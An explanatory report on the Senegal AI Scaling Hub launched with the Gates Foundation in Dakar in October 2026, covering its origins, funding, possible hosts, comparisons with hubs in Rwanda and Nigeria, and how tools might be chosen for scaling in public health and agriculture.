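# The Senegal AI Scaling Hub: moving AI from pilot projects into public services

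## The launch in Dakar and what was agreed

The government of Senegal and the Gates Foundation launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub in Dakar on Thursday 29 October 2026. The joint initiative is meant to move artificial intelligence from experiments into wide use in sectors including health and agriculture. The foundation uses the term "AI scaling hub" for an organisation that selects AI tools already tested in small trials and helps to deploy them widely. The foundation has also agreed to support hubs in Rwanda and Nigeria.

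The fullest account of the launch appeared the same day on the Senegalese news site Senego. According to Ba (2026), in *Sénégal et Fondation Gates lancent à Dakar un hub pour déployer l'IA*, the hub is meant to bring together researchers, start-ups, companies and students around locally designed solutions. Boubacar Roger Thiam, who directs the promotion of the digital economy and partnerships at the digital ministry, described it as a framework for coordinating knowledge, effort and resources. Gabi Adotevi, Senior Program Officer for digital public infrastructure, presented the hub as one part of a wider agreement and expected the effects to show gradually over the next few years in the digital services people use. Digital public infrastructure means the shared systems (identity, payments, data exchange) on which many public services can run.

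Thiam describes the hub as a framework for coordination but does not specify its form. It could be an office with a director, staff and a bank account, or a committee that meets every few months.

The list of sectors is also loose. Ba names health and agriculture as two of several. Xalima's *Intelligence artificielle : le Sénégal veut passer des ambitions aux applications concrètes* (2026), published the next day, refers to several essential sectors of the economy.

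The foundation had another event in Dakar on 29 October, the local edition of Goalkeepers, its yearly gathering on global development. THISDAYLIVE's *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa's Development Challenges* (2026) reports that it was held at the Museum of Black Civilisations and covered AI in healthcare, education and agriculture. The Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers Events* (2026) already listed the date in September. Ba gives no venue for the launch of the hub, so it may have been part of the Goalkeepers programme or a separate ceremony. Some connection seems likely, because the foundation was putting AI at the centre of its public work that autumn. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reported plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years on widening access to AI. It is unknown how much of this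 might reach Senegal.

### What separates a pilot from deployment at scale

English-language coverage followed in November. Whitehead (2026), in *Senegal and Gates Foundation Launch AI Scaling Hub in Dakar*, described the hub's aim as moving AI "from pilot projects into deployed solutions".

A pilot tests a tool at a few sites for a limited time, usually with grant funding and with the developers there to help. Deployment at scale means that ordinary staff use the tool routinely across a region or country, with long-term funding.

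A hypothetical start-up has an app that advises nurses on feverish children, and tests it in eight health posts for six months. It picks posts with a decent phone signal and a head nurse who likes the idea. It trains everyone in person and sends an engineer when the app freezes. A donor pays the fees for the AI model the app uses. At the end of the trial, the nurses want to keep the app.

The ministry now wants the app in every health post in the country, and nearly all of those conditions disappear at that scale. Many posts have a poor signal, and the nurse on duty may have started after the training. The start-up can't send anyone to fix a frozen phone, so someone in the public service has to help. The health budget also has to cover the model fees every year.

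The results from the eight posts are therefore less useful to the ministry than it might hope, because they reflect both the app and the attention around it, and that attention does not scale. A count of users can also mislead. If the app reached every district while a three-year donor grant still paid for it, it would be a very large pilot, because full deployment begins when the ordinary budget and staff take over.

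This idea of scaling is in some tension with how people in Senegal describe their hub. Digital Watch's *Nigeria launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation* describes the Nigerian hub as deploying "proven AI innovations" nationwide, with mature tools preferred to isolated pilots. Ba describes the Senegalese ambition as having Senegalese people design tools that could spread across Africa, rather than merely using what already exists. Creating a tool takes different people and a different amount of time from spreading a proven one. A hub can do both. The Rwandan hub's brief, as Bantu Gazette reported it, is to "identify, develop, and scale" solutions, which leaves room for development work. But if few Senegalese tools have come through a serious pilot, the hub will have to choose between building for some years before it has much to scale and bringing in tools from abroad. It is unclear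 from the accounts of the launch which the partners would prefer.

### The agreement behind the hub

The launch followed a September 2024 meeting between President Bassirou Diomaye Faye and Bill Gates on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly in New York. Samira Njoya reports in We Are Tech Africa that the two agreed to widen cooperation in fields including AI-assisted agriculture, sanitation and digital innovation. In April 2025, the Gates Foundation signed an agreement for a hub in Rwanda around the time of a summit in Kigali, as Devex reported in *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa*. Bantu Gazette reported that month that similar hubs were under discussion for Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria.

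Faye and Gates concluded a strategic partnership worth more than $10 million when they met at the General Assembly on 24 September 2025, according to the Senegalese presidency. Njoya, citing the state broadcaster RTS, writes that the parties signed that day. Biometric Update's *Gates Foundation fuels Senegal’s digital transformation with $10M*, which quotes the presidency's statement, adds that the deal followed many months of negotiation.

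The partnership has three strands:

- an AI hub, which in the presidency's words of 2025 was "to drive innovation in health and agriculture";
- digital public infrastructure, above all a secure digital identity for every citizen;
- a Delivery Unit, the team that is to govern and track the state's digital projects.

Ba's account of the launch, thirteen months later, lists the same three and identifies the Senegal AI Scaling Hub as the first of them. The hub launched in October 2026 therefore carries out a promise made in September 2025 and is not a new agreement.

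The $10 million is for the whole partnership, though a reader who sees it in a headline about the hub could easily mistake it for the hub's own budget. The partners have not made public how they divide the money among the three strands or how long the funding lasts. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the funding period began with the signature in New York or with the launch in Dakar. If it began in New York, more than a year had passed before the hub opened to the public.

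After the launch, Prime Minister Ahmadou Alhaminou Mouhamed Lô met Salman Ahmed, the foundation's president for public policy and advocacy, on 9 November 2026. Bassene (2026) reports in *Dakar : le Premier ministre Ahmadou Alhaminou Mouhamed Lô a reçu le président* that they discussed a stronger partnership and new forms of collaboration, with health and the fight against disease among their shared priorities.

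### Where the hub sits in Senegal's digital strategy

The hub is also one of several national programmes with similar names, which press accounts tend to conflate. They are nested roughly as follows.

- **New Deal Technologique**: the national digital strategy, which Faye launched in February 2025 and which runs to 2034.
  - **Priority Programme no. 8**: the part of the strategy that relies on the two "factories" below.
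    - **Sénégal Digital Factory**: a programme to turn research and student projects into products in nationwide use, launched in April 2026.
      - **Senegal AI Factory**: its flagship component, meant to build national capacity in AI, which officials presented in Tokyo in the summer of 2026.
      - **Senegal AI Scaling Hub**: launched in October 2026, inside the Digital Factory and possibly inside the AI Factory.

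The outermost layer has four pillars, according to Biometric Update: digital sovereignty through sufficient infrastructure, digital delivery of all public services, growth of the digital economy, and regional leadership in technology. By 2034 the government wants at least 80 percent of public services to be available digitally and all of the country's sensitive data to be stored on its own territory. Some of this work started before the hub did. In March 2026, the government unveiled a single portal for citizen services, a sovereign cloud and a $300 million technology investment fund (Fall, 2026, *Senegal Launches Flagship Digital Projects Under its National Technology Program*).

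The Sénégal Digital Factory began at Université Amadou Mahtar Mbow. On 14 April 2026 the digital ministry signed a framework agreement with the United Nations Development Programme, and Ecofin Agency's *Senegal Partners UNDP to Advance AI and Digital Governance* (2026) gave 27 April as the opening date for UniPod, a $1 million innovation centre. According to Onyeagoro's *Senegal Accelerates Digital Transformation with UniPod Innovation Hub and Digital Factory Launch* (2026), UniPod gives students at the university workspace, project support and equipment for making prototypes. The Digital Factory, whose full title ends "From Idea to Product", is the next stage. It is meant to turn students' and researchers' inventions into products that can be sold and used nationwide.

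So the programme that houses the scaling hub starts with ideas and prototypes, well before the stage where a mature tool needs only money and organisation to spread. This probably explains why Ba's account emphasises creation. It also means that the hub could end up serving both inventors who want help with a first product and ministries that want something reliable.

The Senegal AI Factory was presented internationally at a meeting of the HAIP Friends Group, the countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on AI governance. In *Le Sénégal dévoile sa « Senegal AI Factory » à Tokyo*, published on 2 August, Diop (2026) draws on Bassene's *New Deal Technologique : le Sénégal dévoile la « Senegal AI Factory »* and lists its tasks as building national AI capacity, supporting start-ups, conducting applied research and training local talent. These overlap considerably with what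 Thiam later described for the hub. Ba writes that the hub belongs to the Digital Factory and shares the ambition of the AI Factory. This does not establish that the AI Factory contains or runs the hub, so their exact relation remains unclear.

The aim predates these names. Senegal published a national AI strategy in 2023, and OECD's *Stratégie nationale et feuille de route du Sénégal sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* lists "From Lab to Market" and a West African regional AI hub among its six orientations. In August 2026, the government submitted a paper on its approach to AI to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The abstract of ITU's *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026) covers the 2023 strategy, training, and a language-model service that a laboratory at Cheikh Anta Diop University developed to run on a national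 supercomputer. It mentions neither the AI Factory nor the scaling hub. The omission may mean nothing, since an abstract is short, but Senegal submitted the paper ten days after Diop reported on the AI Factory in Tokyo, which suggests that the pieces do not yet form one plan. The university's service looks like a natural partner for the hub, but Ba's account mentions no link.

### Was the hub already running in the spring of 2026?

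The hub launched in October, but some coverage is dated November because it was published later. Ba's story went online at 17:53 on 29 October, Xalima's the following day, and Whitehead's English report on 6 November.

An earlier interview is harder to reconcile with the launch. Clarke (2026), in *Gates Foundation Deepens Africa Commitment, Betting on Local Institutions and AI*, spoke with the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, and its Africa director, Paulin Basinga, during a visit to Kenya around the end of March 2026. The article, online by 6 May, says the foundation had "already established AI hubs in Rwanda and Senegal", about half a year before the ceremony in Dakar.

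The words are Clarke's own summary, not a quotation from either executive, so they are weak evidence. The simplest explanation is that someone dated the hub from the September 2025 agreement. A funder may consider a hub established once a partnership is signed and funded, even if nobody has hired a director yet. It is also possible that a small team was already working in Dakar by the spring and that the October event only made it public, since new institutions often start work before they are launched.

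A third possibility, though a weak one, is a mix-up of names. Accrue's *Lancement*, an entry on an events site, advertised the official launch of an "AI Hub Sénégal" in Dakar on 26 August 2025. It doesn't mention the foundation, and the date is a month before the New York agreement. Anyone searching for the scaling hub's origins will come across this entry, but it isn't enough evidence to treat the two hubs as the same.

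The hub launched publicly on 29 October 2026, but the date work began is unknown. A dated appointment or a first grant payment would establish when work began.

### What the partners have not made public

The evidence for all this is thin. Ba's article is short and takes Thiam's description of the hub from another news site, Thieydakar, so the main official statement of the hub's purpose is available only as a secondhand paraphrase. A release from the digital ministry, a dispatch from the state news agency APS or a notice from the foundation would be better evidence. None about the launch had surfaced by early December 2026, though one may well exist.

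On the available accounts, these things remain unknown:

- which institution hosts the hub, who directs it and whether it has a legal existence of its own;
- the hub's share of the $10 million, how long that share has to last, and what the Senegalese state adds;
- the first tools it will support, and whether they exist already;
- any target that an outsider could check, such as a number of clinics, farmers or districts by a given year;
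- the text of the September 2025 agreement, which might answer several of the other questions.

Some of these gaps are normal five weeks after a launch. The hub has good reason to compare candidates before naming its first tools. The lack of a named host is more surprising, because the Rwandan partners named theirs when they signed, and the Senegalese agreement was already thirteen months old.

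## Who runs the hub and who pays for it

Senegal has not yet named an institution to host the hub. The host will hire the hub's staff, hold its bank account and sign its contracts with the companies whose tools it spreads. If one of those tools fails, ministers and journalists will go to the host first. Rwanda, Nigeria and Ethiopia, working with the same funder, have each chosen a different kind of institution as host.

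### Hosts in other countries

Rwanda put its hub in the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR), which sits under the ICT ministry. The centre grew out of a 2020 agreement with the World Economic Forum, Devex reported. It opened in March 2022 with a particular focus on data governance and AI, according to the Forum's *Rwanda Launches Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution, Joins Global Network* (2022). The centre had been open for three years when the government and the Gates Foundation signed the hub agreement in April 2025.

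C4IR, which houses Rwanda's scaling hub, has worked mostly on policy. On 8 June 2026 the Rwandan cabinet approved a separate National Artificial Intelligence Agency to coordinate public and private AI projects and support their deployment (Njoya, 2026, *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation*). Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, said that the agency builds on C4IR and does not replace it. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*, she describes C4IR as a platform for policy, coordination and regulatory experiments, and says the agency will take on operational work, including scaling AI solutions. That is much the same job as the hub's, and it is unclear whether C4IR or the agency will be running the hub in two years.

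In Nigeria, a minister answers publicly for the hub, but the government does not hold its grant. The communications ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with the Gates Foundation in Abuja in June 2025, and *Nigeria Launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation to Accelerate Innovation* (Bilali, 2025) names Lagos Business School, part of the private Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos, as a partner. The money for the Nigerian platform went to the university's own foundation, according to the Gates Foundation's grant page, *Pan-Atlantic University Foundation* (2025).

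Ethiopia chose a state institute, on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 the foundation committed $350,000 to the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute to develop, pilot and scale uses of AI in health, agriculture and public services, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute* (2025). The same month it committed another $350,000 to the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's advisory organisation in London, to strengthen the Ethiopian institute so that it could lead the country's AI work and serve as a hub for health uses, according to the Gates Foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2025). Giving the adviser as much as the institute suggests that the foundation did not think the institute was ready to run a hub alone. Neither grant description includes the term "AI scaling hub", so this may be a lighter version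 of the same idea.

Kenya has no host for a hub yet. The foundation was in talks with Kenyan government partners in the spring of 2026, and Clarke mentions two universities in connection with those talks: the University of Nairobi, where the foundation has paid for data analysis and modelling, and Kenyatta University, which has a centre for AI. Meanwhile the foundation is paying for deployment in Kenya without a hub. In August 2026 it committed $3,694,404 over 35 months, or about $106,000 a month, to AMREF, a large African health organisation, to get AI tools into use in primary care, according to the Gates Foundation's *AMREF Health Africa* (2026). A funder that wants one kind of tool in one kind of clinic can evidently fund an organisation that already works there. A hub has to offer something more, such as a fair choice between rival tools or a way into the state's own budget.

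### What speaks for each kind of host

Take the start-up's app for feverish children again, and suppose that the hub wants it in every health post in the country.

A hub inside the digital ministry has the most direct access to the state's networks and records, and its minister can ask for a budget line when the grant runs out. It still has to persuade the health ministry, which runs the health posts. Public pay scales may be too low for good engineers, purchasing rules can hold up a contract for months, and the next minister may prefer other projects. A ministry that has publicly announced the app also has little reason to look hard for the app's failings.

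An independent centre can hire faster and take grants directly. It can also tell a start-up that its app isn't good enough without embarrassing a minister. But health post staff don't have to follow the centre's recommendations, and if it depends on grants, it may close just when the health ministry needs help with the second year of use.

Universities outlast governments and have people who know how to run a trial. But their staff build careers by publishing and inventing things, and they get very little credit for answering calls from health posts for five years.

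The hardest part of scaling is getting regular public budgets and staff to take over the tools, which is easier for a host in the state or close to it, whereas testing is better done by a body further away. A hub could split the two jobs, with a public body spreading the tools and a university evaluating them under a separate contract. Nigeria's arrangement has both kinds of partner, but the university side holds the grant for the platform itself, so the arrangement would also need an outside evaluator.

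The evidence about who runs the Senegal hub is weak. Ba quotes no director of the hub, and the official who described it, Boubacar Roger Thiam, works for the digital ministry, which suggests that the ministry or a body under it is in charge. The programme that houses the hub began at a university, so Université Amadou Mahtar Mbow is another possible host. Sénégal Numérique (SENUM), the state's digital company, could also run it, because it already receives money from the foundation.

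Senegal also has a 20-member National Digital Council that could supervise the hub without hosting it. Launch Base Africa's *Senegal enlists executives from tech startups InTouch, Wave, others* (2025) names the council's co-chairs as Oumar Cissé, head of the payments company InTouch, and Coura Tine, a regional director of the mobile-money company Wave. They know how to get a digital service to millions of people. But their companies might want to sell services to the projects they would be supervising, so the council would need rules on conflicts of interest before taking on that role.

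### Pledges and recorded grants

Ministers and press reports usually cite the amount pledged at the signing ceremony. The foundation's grant pages list the amount committed, the purpose and the duration. A commitment is firmer than a pledge, but it does not show how much the recipient has spent.

The amount pledged and the amount granted can differ widely. In Rwanda, the April 2025 pledge was for "up to $7.5 million" over three years, according to The New Times' *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*. Six months later, Yves Iradukunda, minister of state at the ICT ministry, told senators that the funding had reached $17.5 million, and The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) attributed the whole sum to the Gates Foundation. But the foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025) lists a grant of $7,374,838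 for the hub, dated to the month after that announcement. This is close to the first figure and about $10 million less than the second.

The missing $10 million need not be a mistake. It could be separate grants for particular tools, a commitment still to come, or other partners' money that the minister included. Until someone identifies it, $7.4 million is the safer figure for what the hub itself has.

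Digital Watch reported that Nigeria's pledge was also for up to $7.5 million, but Bilali's report of the same ceremony omitted "up to" and called it a "$7.5 million commitment". The grant is for $4,625,024, or 62 percent of the maximum. More may follow, but the foundation had not committed the full $7.5 million, so Nigerian officials could not count on it.

| Country | Recipient | Announced | Committed | Months | Per month |
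|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | C4IR | up to $7.5 million, later $17.5 million | $7,374,838 | 34 | about $217,000 |
| Nigeria | Pan-Atlantic University Foundation | up to $7.5 million | $4,625,024 | 35 | about $132,000 |
| Ethiopia | Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute | no separate pledge known | $350,000 | 24 | about $15,000 |
| Ethiopia | Tony Blair Institute, to support the Ethiopian institute | no separate pledge known | $350,000 | 25 | $14,000 |
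| Senegal | SENUM, for digital public infrastructure and not for the hub | part of more than $10 million, probably | $1,500,000 | 24 | $62,500 |

Nigeria has more than fifteen times as many people as Rwanda, but its hub has only a little over half as much money each month as Rwanda's. The foundation clearly did not size these grants by the number of potential users. They look more like an organisation's budget, covering salaries, some support for start-ups and perhaps some computing. Neither grant would pay for phones, connections and model fees across a whole country, so even a well-funded hub has to find somebody else to pay for large-scale deployment.

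### Senegal's share

Only one recorded grant, to SENUM, clearly matches part of the Senegalese agreement. The Gates Foundation's *Senegal Numérique (SENUM-SA)* (2026) lists a July 2026 commitment of $1.5 million over 24 months to widen access to digital public infrastructure and draw lessons for other countries. That purpose fits the second strand of the September 2025 agreement. If the grant is part of that agreement, at least $8.5 million remains for the hub, the Delivery Unit and any further work on digital identity.

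The hub's share of that money is a guess. If the partners split the $10 million equally among the three strands, the hub would get about $3.3 million, or roughly $93,000 a month over three years, which is well below Nigeria's figure. An unequal split could put the hub's monthly funding above Nigeria's or leave it with very little.

No grant to the Senegalese hub itself had been found on the foundation's grant pages by early December 2026, but this does not rule out funding from the foundation. The Rwandan partners signed in April 2025 and the Nigerian partners in June, and the foundation dated both grants to November, five to seven months later. The same delay would put a Senegalese grant between March and May 2027 if counted from the launch in Dakar, but would make it long overdue if counted from the signature in New York. The money may also go through a contractor, or through a grant whose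 stated purpose does not mention a hub.

Outsiders could be confident about who runs and pays for the hub once they can find an official act naming its host and director, a grant page or published budget showing the amount allocated to the hub, and a line for the hub in Senegal's state budget. The state budget line would be the most informative because it would show that the government expects to keep paying.

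### The $1 billion plan

The foundation's September 2026 plan to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years is far larger than any of these sums. According to allAfrica, roughly 40 percent will go to education, 40 percent to health care, 10 percent to agriculture and 10 percent to digital groundwork, including datasets in languages that AI tools handle badly. The Rwandan and Nigerian grants total $12 million, equivalent to 1.2 percent of $1 billion, but they probably aren't part of the plan because the foundation made them ten months earlier.

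The announcement divides the money by subject, not by country, and commits none of it specifically to Senegal. The health share also has to cover drug and vaccine discovery, and the education share covers classrooms in the United States. Farm advice, one of the two sectors Senegal named for its hub, falls under the agriculture share, which is about $100 million for the whole world.

The Senegalese partners have not named education so far, although it has one of the two largest shares of the funder's budget and the Rwandan and Nigerian grants both include it. If they add it in 2027, the budget may be part of the reason.

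### How far the Rwandan and Nigerian hubs had got

Rwanda was the first to sign and should be the furthest along. Iradukunda told senators in October 2025 that the government would begin implementing the hub in 2026 and that he expected a first set of applications to be running that year, although iAfrica called it Africa's "first operational AI Scaling Hub". In June 2026 The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* listed the hub among the ICT ministry's ongoing programmes.

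The Rwandan hub was active by the middle of 2026, but it is unclear whether any of its first applications had reached routine use by the end of the year. Money did not seem to have solved the start-ups' problems. In August, software developers were asking for better infrastructure and more opportunities in the private sector, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). They made these requests to the new agency rather than the hub, although part of the hub's budget was set aside for local start-ups.

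Less is certain about Nigeria's hub. The stated purpose of its November 2025 grant was the "establishment and operation" of a national platform, so the hub was apparently not yet fully established five months after its official launch. It may have been active in 2026, but what it did that year is unknown.

Both grants run until the autumn of 2028, and by December 2026 just over a third of that time had passed. Neither hub had a tool in national use, but it is too early to call them failures or to cite them as proof that the model works. Senegal therefore does not yet have a finished example to copy.

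### What the Delivery Unit does

The Delivery Unit, the third strand of Senegal's agreement, is relevant to who is accountable for results. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, the presidency said the unit was meant to ensure transparency and efficiency.

Delivery units became well known in Britain under Tony Blair, whose government set one up in 2001. Usually, a small team close to a minister or head of government takes a short list of priorities and agrees a dated target for each. The team collects figures every few weeks. When a project falls behind, the team finds out why and takes the problem to someone with the power to fix it.

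Suppose the hub promises to have the fever app in 200 health posts by June, and in April only 60 have it. The unit would ask why. If the phones are stuck in customs, a call from the prime minister's office might free them within a week, which few hubs could arrange themselves. But the unit would be tracking how many health posts have the app. Someone else has to check whether the app helps the children, because a project can meet every delivery target even if it doesn't.

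It is not clear whether the unit will track the hub. If it does, one funder pays for both the hub and the team that checks on it, under a single agreement. That would be a reason to publish the unit's figures, though the arrangement isn't improper.

Senegal has other delivery units that are easy to confuse with this one. In November 2024 the foundation committed $3,347,722 over 48 months for the Tony Blair Institute to set one up in the health ministry, according to the Gates Foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2024). The agriculture ministry has its own, which is responsible for carrying out a farming programme with the World Bank, according to the World Bank's *Senegal launches AgriConnect Compact to transform its agriculture sector* (2026). The digital and health units could therefore both ask for figures on a health app from the hub, and the digital and agriculture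 units could do the same for a farm-advice service. Unless the government decides early which unit leads, start-ups will fill in the same forms twice and each unit may assume the other is dealing with a delay.

### The funder's influence on national priorities

Large private foundations are often criticized because they can steer a country's priorities although its voters cannot remove them. Njoya reports in *Gates Foundation commits over $10 million to Senegal's Tech New Deal* that Senegal has budgeted CFA1,105 billion, about $2 billion, for its digital strategy. The foundation's $10 million is half of one percent of that, but it can still strongly influence which new projects happen, because most of a government's money goes to salaries, debt and commitments from earlier years. Those projects then take up the time of officials and nurses, which the grant may not pay for.

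The criticism is stronger when one funder supports several parts of the same process. In Senegal the Gates Foundation supports the hub, the unit that monitors digital projects, and the unit inside the health ministry. In April 2026 it added $600,000 to support a Delivery Unit's "technical coordination and prioritization of family planning programming", according to the Gates Foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2026). The foundation has a long-standing interest in family planning, and it is paying for a team that serves the state to prioritise it. The government may well have wanted this, but the grant page does not show who proposed it.

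The Gates Foundation also funds similar work outside Senegal. In Zambia it committed $883,773 to strengthen coordination and governance inside the health ministry, according to its *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2026). In Kenya it is paying AMREF to spread AI tools in clinics and the medicines regulator $600,000 to put rules for medical software into practice, according to its *Kenya Pharmacy and Poisons Board* (2026). The Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are the three funders of a $60 million programme to produce evidence on AI in health care, according to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa* (2026).

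Each of these grants is easy to defend, because regulators in poor countries are short of money and far too few AI tools have been properly tested. There is no sign here that a regulator or researcher softened a finding, but people may hesitate to reject a tool when its main backer also pays their salaries. The evidence programme has some protection from this because it has two other funders.

*Senegal*, the Gates Foundation's page on its work in the country, describes the foundation's general approach as working where its expertise overlaps with the government's priorities under the national strategy for 2025–2029 and the longer-term Senegal 2050 vision. This is a good reply to the criticism that the foundation imposes projects nobody in Dakar asked for, but a weaker one to the criticism that it selects which priorities advance, because a government with twenty priorities and a donor for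 six of them will tend to make progress on those six.

Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, makes a different case in Clarke's interview. He says the foundation, which intends to close by 2045, is trying to build "strong institutional partnerships that are going to outlive us". He also describes aid cuts by the United States, Britain, France, Germany and others. These cuts make the foundation's money more valuable to African governments, but also leave them with fewer other donors to turn to if they dislike its terms.

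Bill Gates writes in the foundation's 2026 annual report, quoted by allAfrica, that if distribution is left to the market, the most capable tools will go first to those "most able to pay for them". If he is right, turning the foundation down would leave much of the choice to technology companies rather than to Senegalese voters. This seems the best of the replies, though it justifies spending the money without doing much to settle who should choose the tools.

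The foundation's Africa director, Paulin Basinga, has also warned against treating AI as an automatic response to every problem, as reported in Capital FM's *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI* (2026). This advice is sensible but hard for an AI scaling hub to follow, because the hub works only on AI. If the best remedy for late referrals is a second ambulance, the hub can only leave the problem to others.

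Ministers in the partner countries present the hubs as their own projects. Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's digital minister, said that working with the foundation strengthens the country's capacity to have AI developed responsibly and deployed fairly. Iradukunda told Rwandan senators that the hub's budget would keep growing and thanked the foundation. The timing partly supports Senegal's claim to its hub, because its 2023 plan for a regional AI hub came a year before President Faye and Gates began to discuss cooperation.

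The idea of a hub was therefore at least partly Senegalese. The funder seems to have had more influence on its form, since the hubs in Rwanda, Nigeria and Senegal share a name and a focus on health and agriculture. How much this matters depends on who can approve or refuse a tool, which the partners have not made public. It also depends on how much the state contributes, because a government that pays a good part of the cost is in a better position to refuse.

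## Choosing which AI tools to expand

No selection rules or call for proposals from the Senegalese hub had been made public by early December 2026. The hub will need them soon because its budget will probably cover only a handful of tools, and many Dakar start-ups with health apps will want theirs to be chosen.

Nigeria's hub is further along. On 26 June 2026 the digital minister, Bosun Tijani, inaugurated it and opened the Scaling AI for Development (SAID) Challenge, which connects public institutions with Nigerian start-ups. Onyemachi (2026), in *NAISH*, quotes Tijani's invitation to anyone "building proven AI solutions that can improve public service delivery". Much depends on what counts as "proven", which the article does not define. The prize money is also uncertain. The headline *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (Oluokun, 2026) suggests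 $7.5 million, but that was the most the foundation pledged in 2025 for the whole hub, so the challenge itself probably has much less.

The Nigerian hub has at least narrowed its subjects. *Open Roles at the Nigeria AI Scaling Hub*, a recruitment notice from the government's AI centre, NCAIR, gives maternal health, malaria prevention and education as examples of the hub's priorities. "Malaria prevention" is more useful guidance than "health" because most applicants can see from it that they don't qualify.

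Rwandan officials started with a list of five projects, which they published in October 2025, before the hub had begun work. It is unclear how they chose them.

### From a long list to a short one

A hub will choose better if it first asks the ministry that runs a service what goes wrong most often, whom this harms and what the ministry has already tried. If it starts by asking start-ups what they have built, the answers will reflect the start-ups' interests more than the service's needs.

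EdTech Hub (2025), a research partnership on technology in schools, ran a call for proposals along these lines. Only government teams working on education could apply. They needed a current problem in their service and staff time to work on it, but they didn't need expertise in AI. But the call asked for problems that AI could help with, so AI was part of the solution from the start.

Most calls for applications start from the technology. In February 2026, Senegal's digital ministry invited start-ups in AI, deep tech and geospatial services to join a support programme, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Senegal opens applications for ‘Goin’ Digital’ startup program* (2026). Choosing companies by what they make suits a programme meant to help young companies, but it would leave a scaling hub with tools that weren't chosen to meet a specific need, such as something a health post lacks.

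The next thing to check is whether something simpler would do. "It is not every time you need to deploy AI", Paulin Basinga told a meeting on AI agents in Nairobi in November 2026, according to Capital FM. He thinks AI can support overstretched health workers, reduce medical errors and improve the distribution of medicines. But he warned that it can't replace investment in basic services, and that countries need data, skills and evidence before they can use it well.

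In the fever app example, if nurses misjudge fevers because the health post has run out of malaria tests, the money should go to tests. If they have forgotten the treatment protocol, a printed chart above the desk may solve most of the problem for very little money. The app is worth expanding only if it does something the chart can't, such as handling an unusual combination of symptoms. Since the hub works only on AI, the health ministry should make this comparison, preferably before it meets any of the start-ups.

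Then comes the evidence. There may not be much of it: a rapid review of Nigeria, *The utilization of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning (ML) for health*, describes the documentation of AI deployment in African health systems as comparatively sparse. A hub can still sort its candidates by how far they have got. Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), the $60 million programme that the Gates Foundation funds with two partners, offers a good model. J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) RFP* (2026) sets out two tracks for clinical decision support tools, meaning software that advises a health worker on triage, diagnosis or referral:

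- Tools early in deployment can get up to $1 million for a study of whether they are safe and usable, whether staff adopt them and whether they fit into the working day.
- Tools ready for deployment at scale can get up to $3 million for a rigorous study of their effect on patients' health and on the health system.

A hub that used this division would send the first group for testing and consider only the second for national use. The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a research organisation in Nairobi, made a similar distinction in 2025 when it limited a scaling competition to tools already in use. In its *AI4D Innovation Scaling Challenge FAQs*, ACTS asked for "demonstrated impact in real-life conditions", which rules out prototypes and most student projects. Much of what the Sénégal Digital Factory produces would not meet that requirement at first.

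Novelty is a common selection criterion that the hub should leave out. GSMA, the association of mobile operators, warns applicants to its innovation fund in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it turns down projects too similar to their competitors' products. That makes sense for a fund that wants new ideas, but a scaling hub should be willing to expand the fourth triage tool on the market if its makers respond when users need help.

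Each tool also needs a public body to own it. That body must have authority over the people who will use the tool, name a manager for it and say which budget will eventually pay for it. A letter of support is not enough. EdTech Hub's condition about staff time is an easy way to test whether a body is serious, since a department that can't spare anyone for a few months of preparation is unlikely to look after the tool for ten years. If no such body comes forward, the hub should drop the tool, even if it works well.

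### Estimating the benefit at scale

The last step is arithmetic. The figures that follow are invented and serve only as an illustration.

In a pilot, a decision support tool cuts errors by 3 percentage points, say from 20 percent of consultations to 17 percent. If staff used it in all of the country's 1 million annual visits, it would avoid 30,000 errors a year. The start-up will use this figure in its presentation.

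Now suppose that 40 percent of clinics have the tool and that their staff use it in half of their visits. Assuming that those clinics are of average size, the tool plays a part in 20 percent of all visits:

1,000,000 visits × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.03 = 6,000 errors avoided

The tool works as well as it did in the pilot but delivers only a fifth of the promised benefit. The hub could reach 12,000 by doubling the number of clinics or by persuading staff to use the tool in every visit. Adding clinics requires more phones and trainers. Money has less influence on how often staff use the tool, which depends on whether a nurse with forty people waiting finds it worth the extra minutes.

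The 3-point effect is also uncertain. If the researchers averaged over all visits in the pilot clinics, including those in which nurses ignored the tool, the figure already reflects some non-use, and multiplying by one half counts part of that non-use twice. For example, if nurses in the pilot used the tool in 75 percent of visits and it made no difference to the rest, the effect per use was 4 points, and the national estimate rises to 8,000. But the 3-point figure is at least as likely to be too high as too low, because the pilot clinics probably had better support than the rest of the country will get. If the effect per use falls to 1.5 points, the estimate is 3,000.

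The same calculation applies to the printed chart. If it cuts errors by only 1 percentage point, but 90 percent of clinics put it up and staff follow it in 80 percent of visits, it avoids 7,200 errors, compared with 6,000 for the tool. A hub that compared only pilot results would have picked the tool, because its effect was three times as large.

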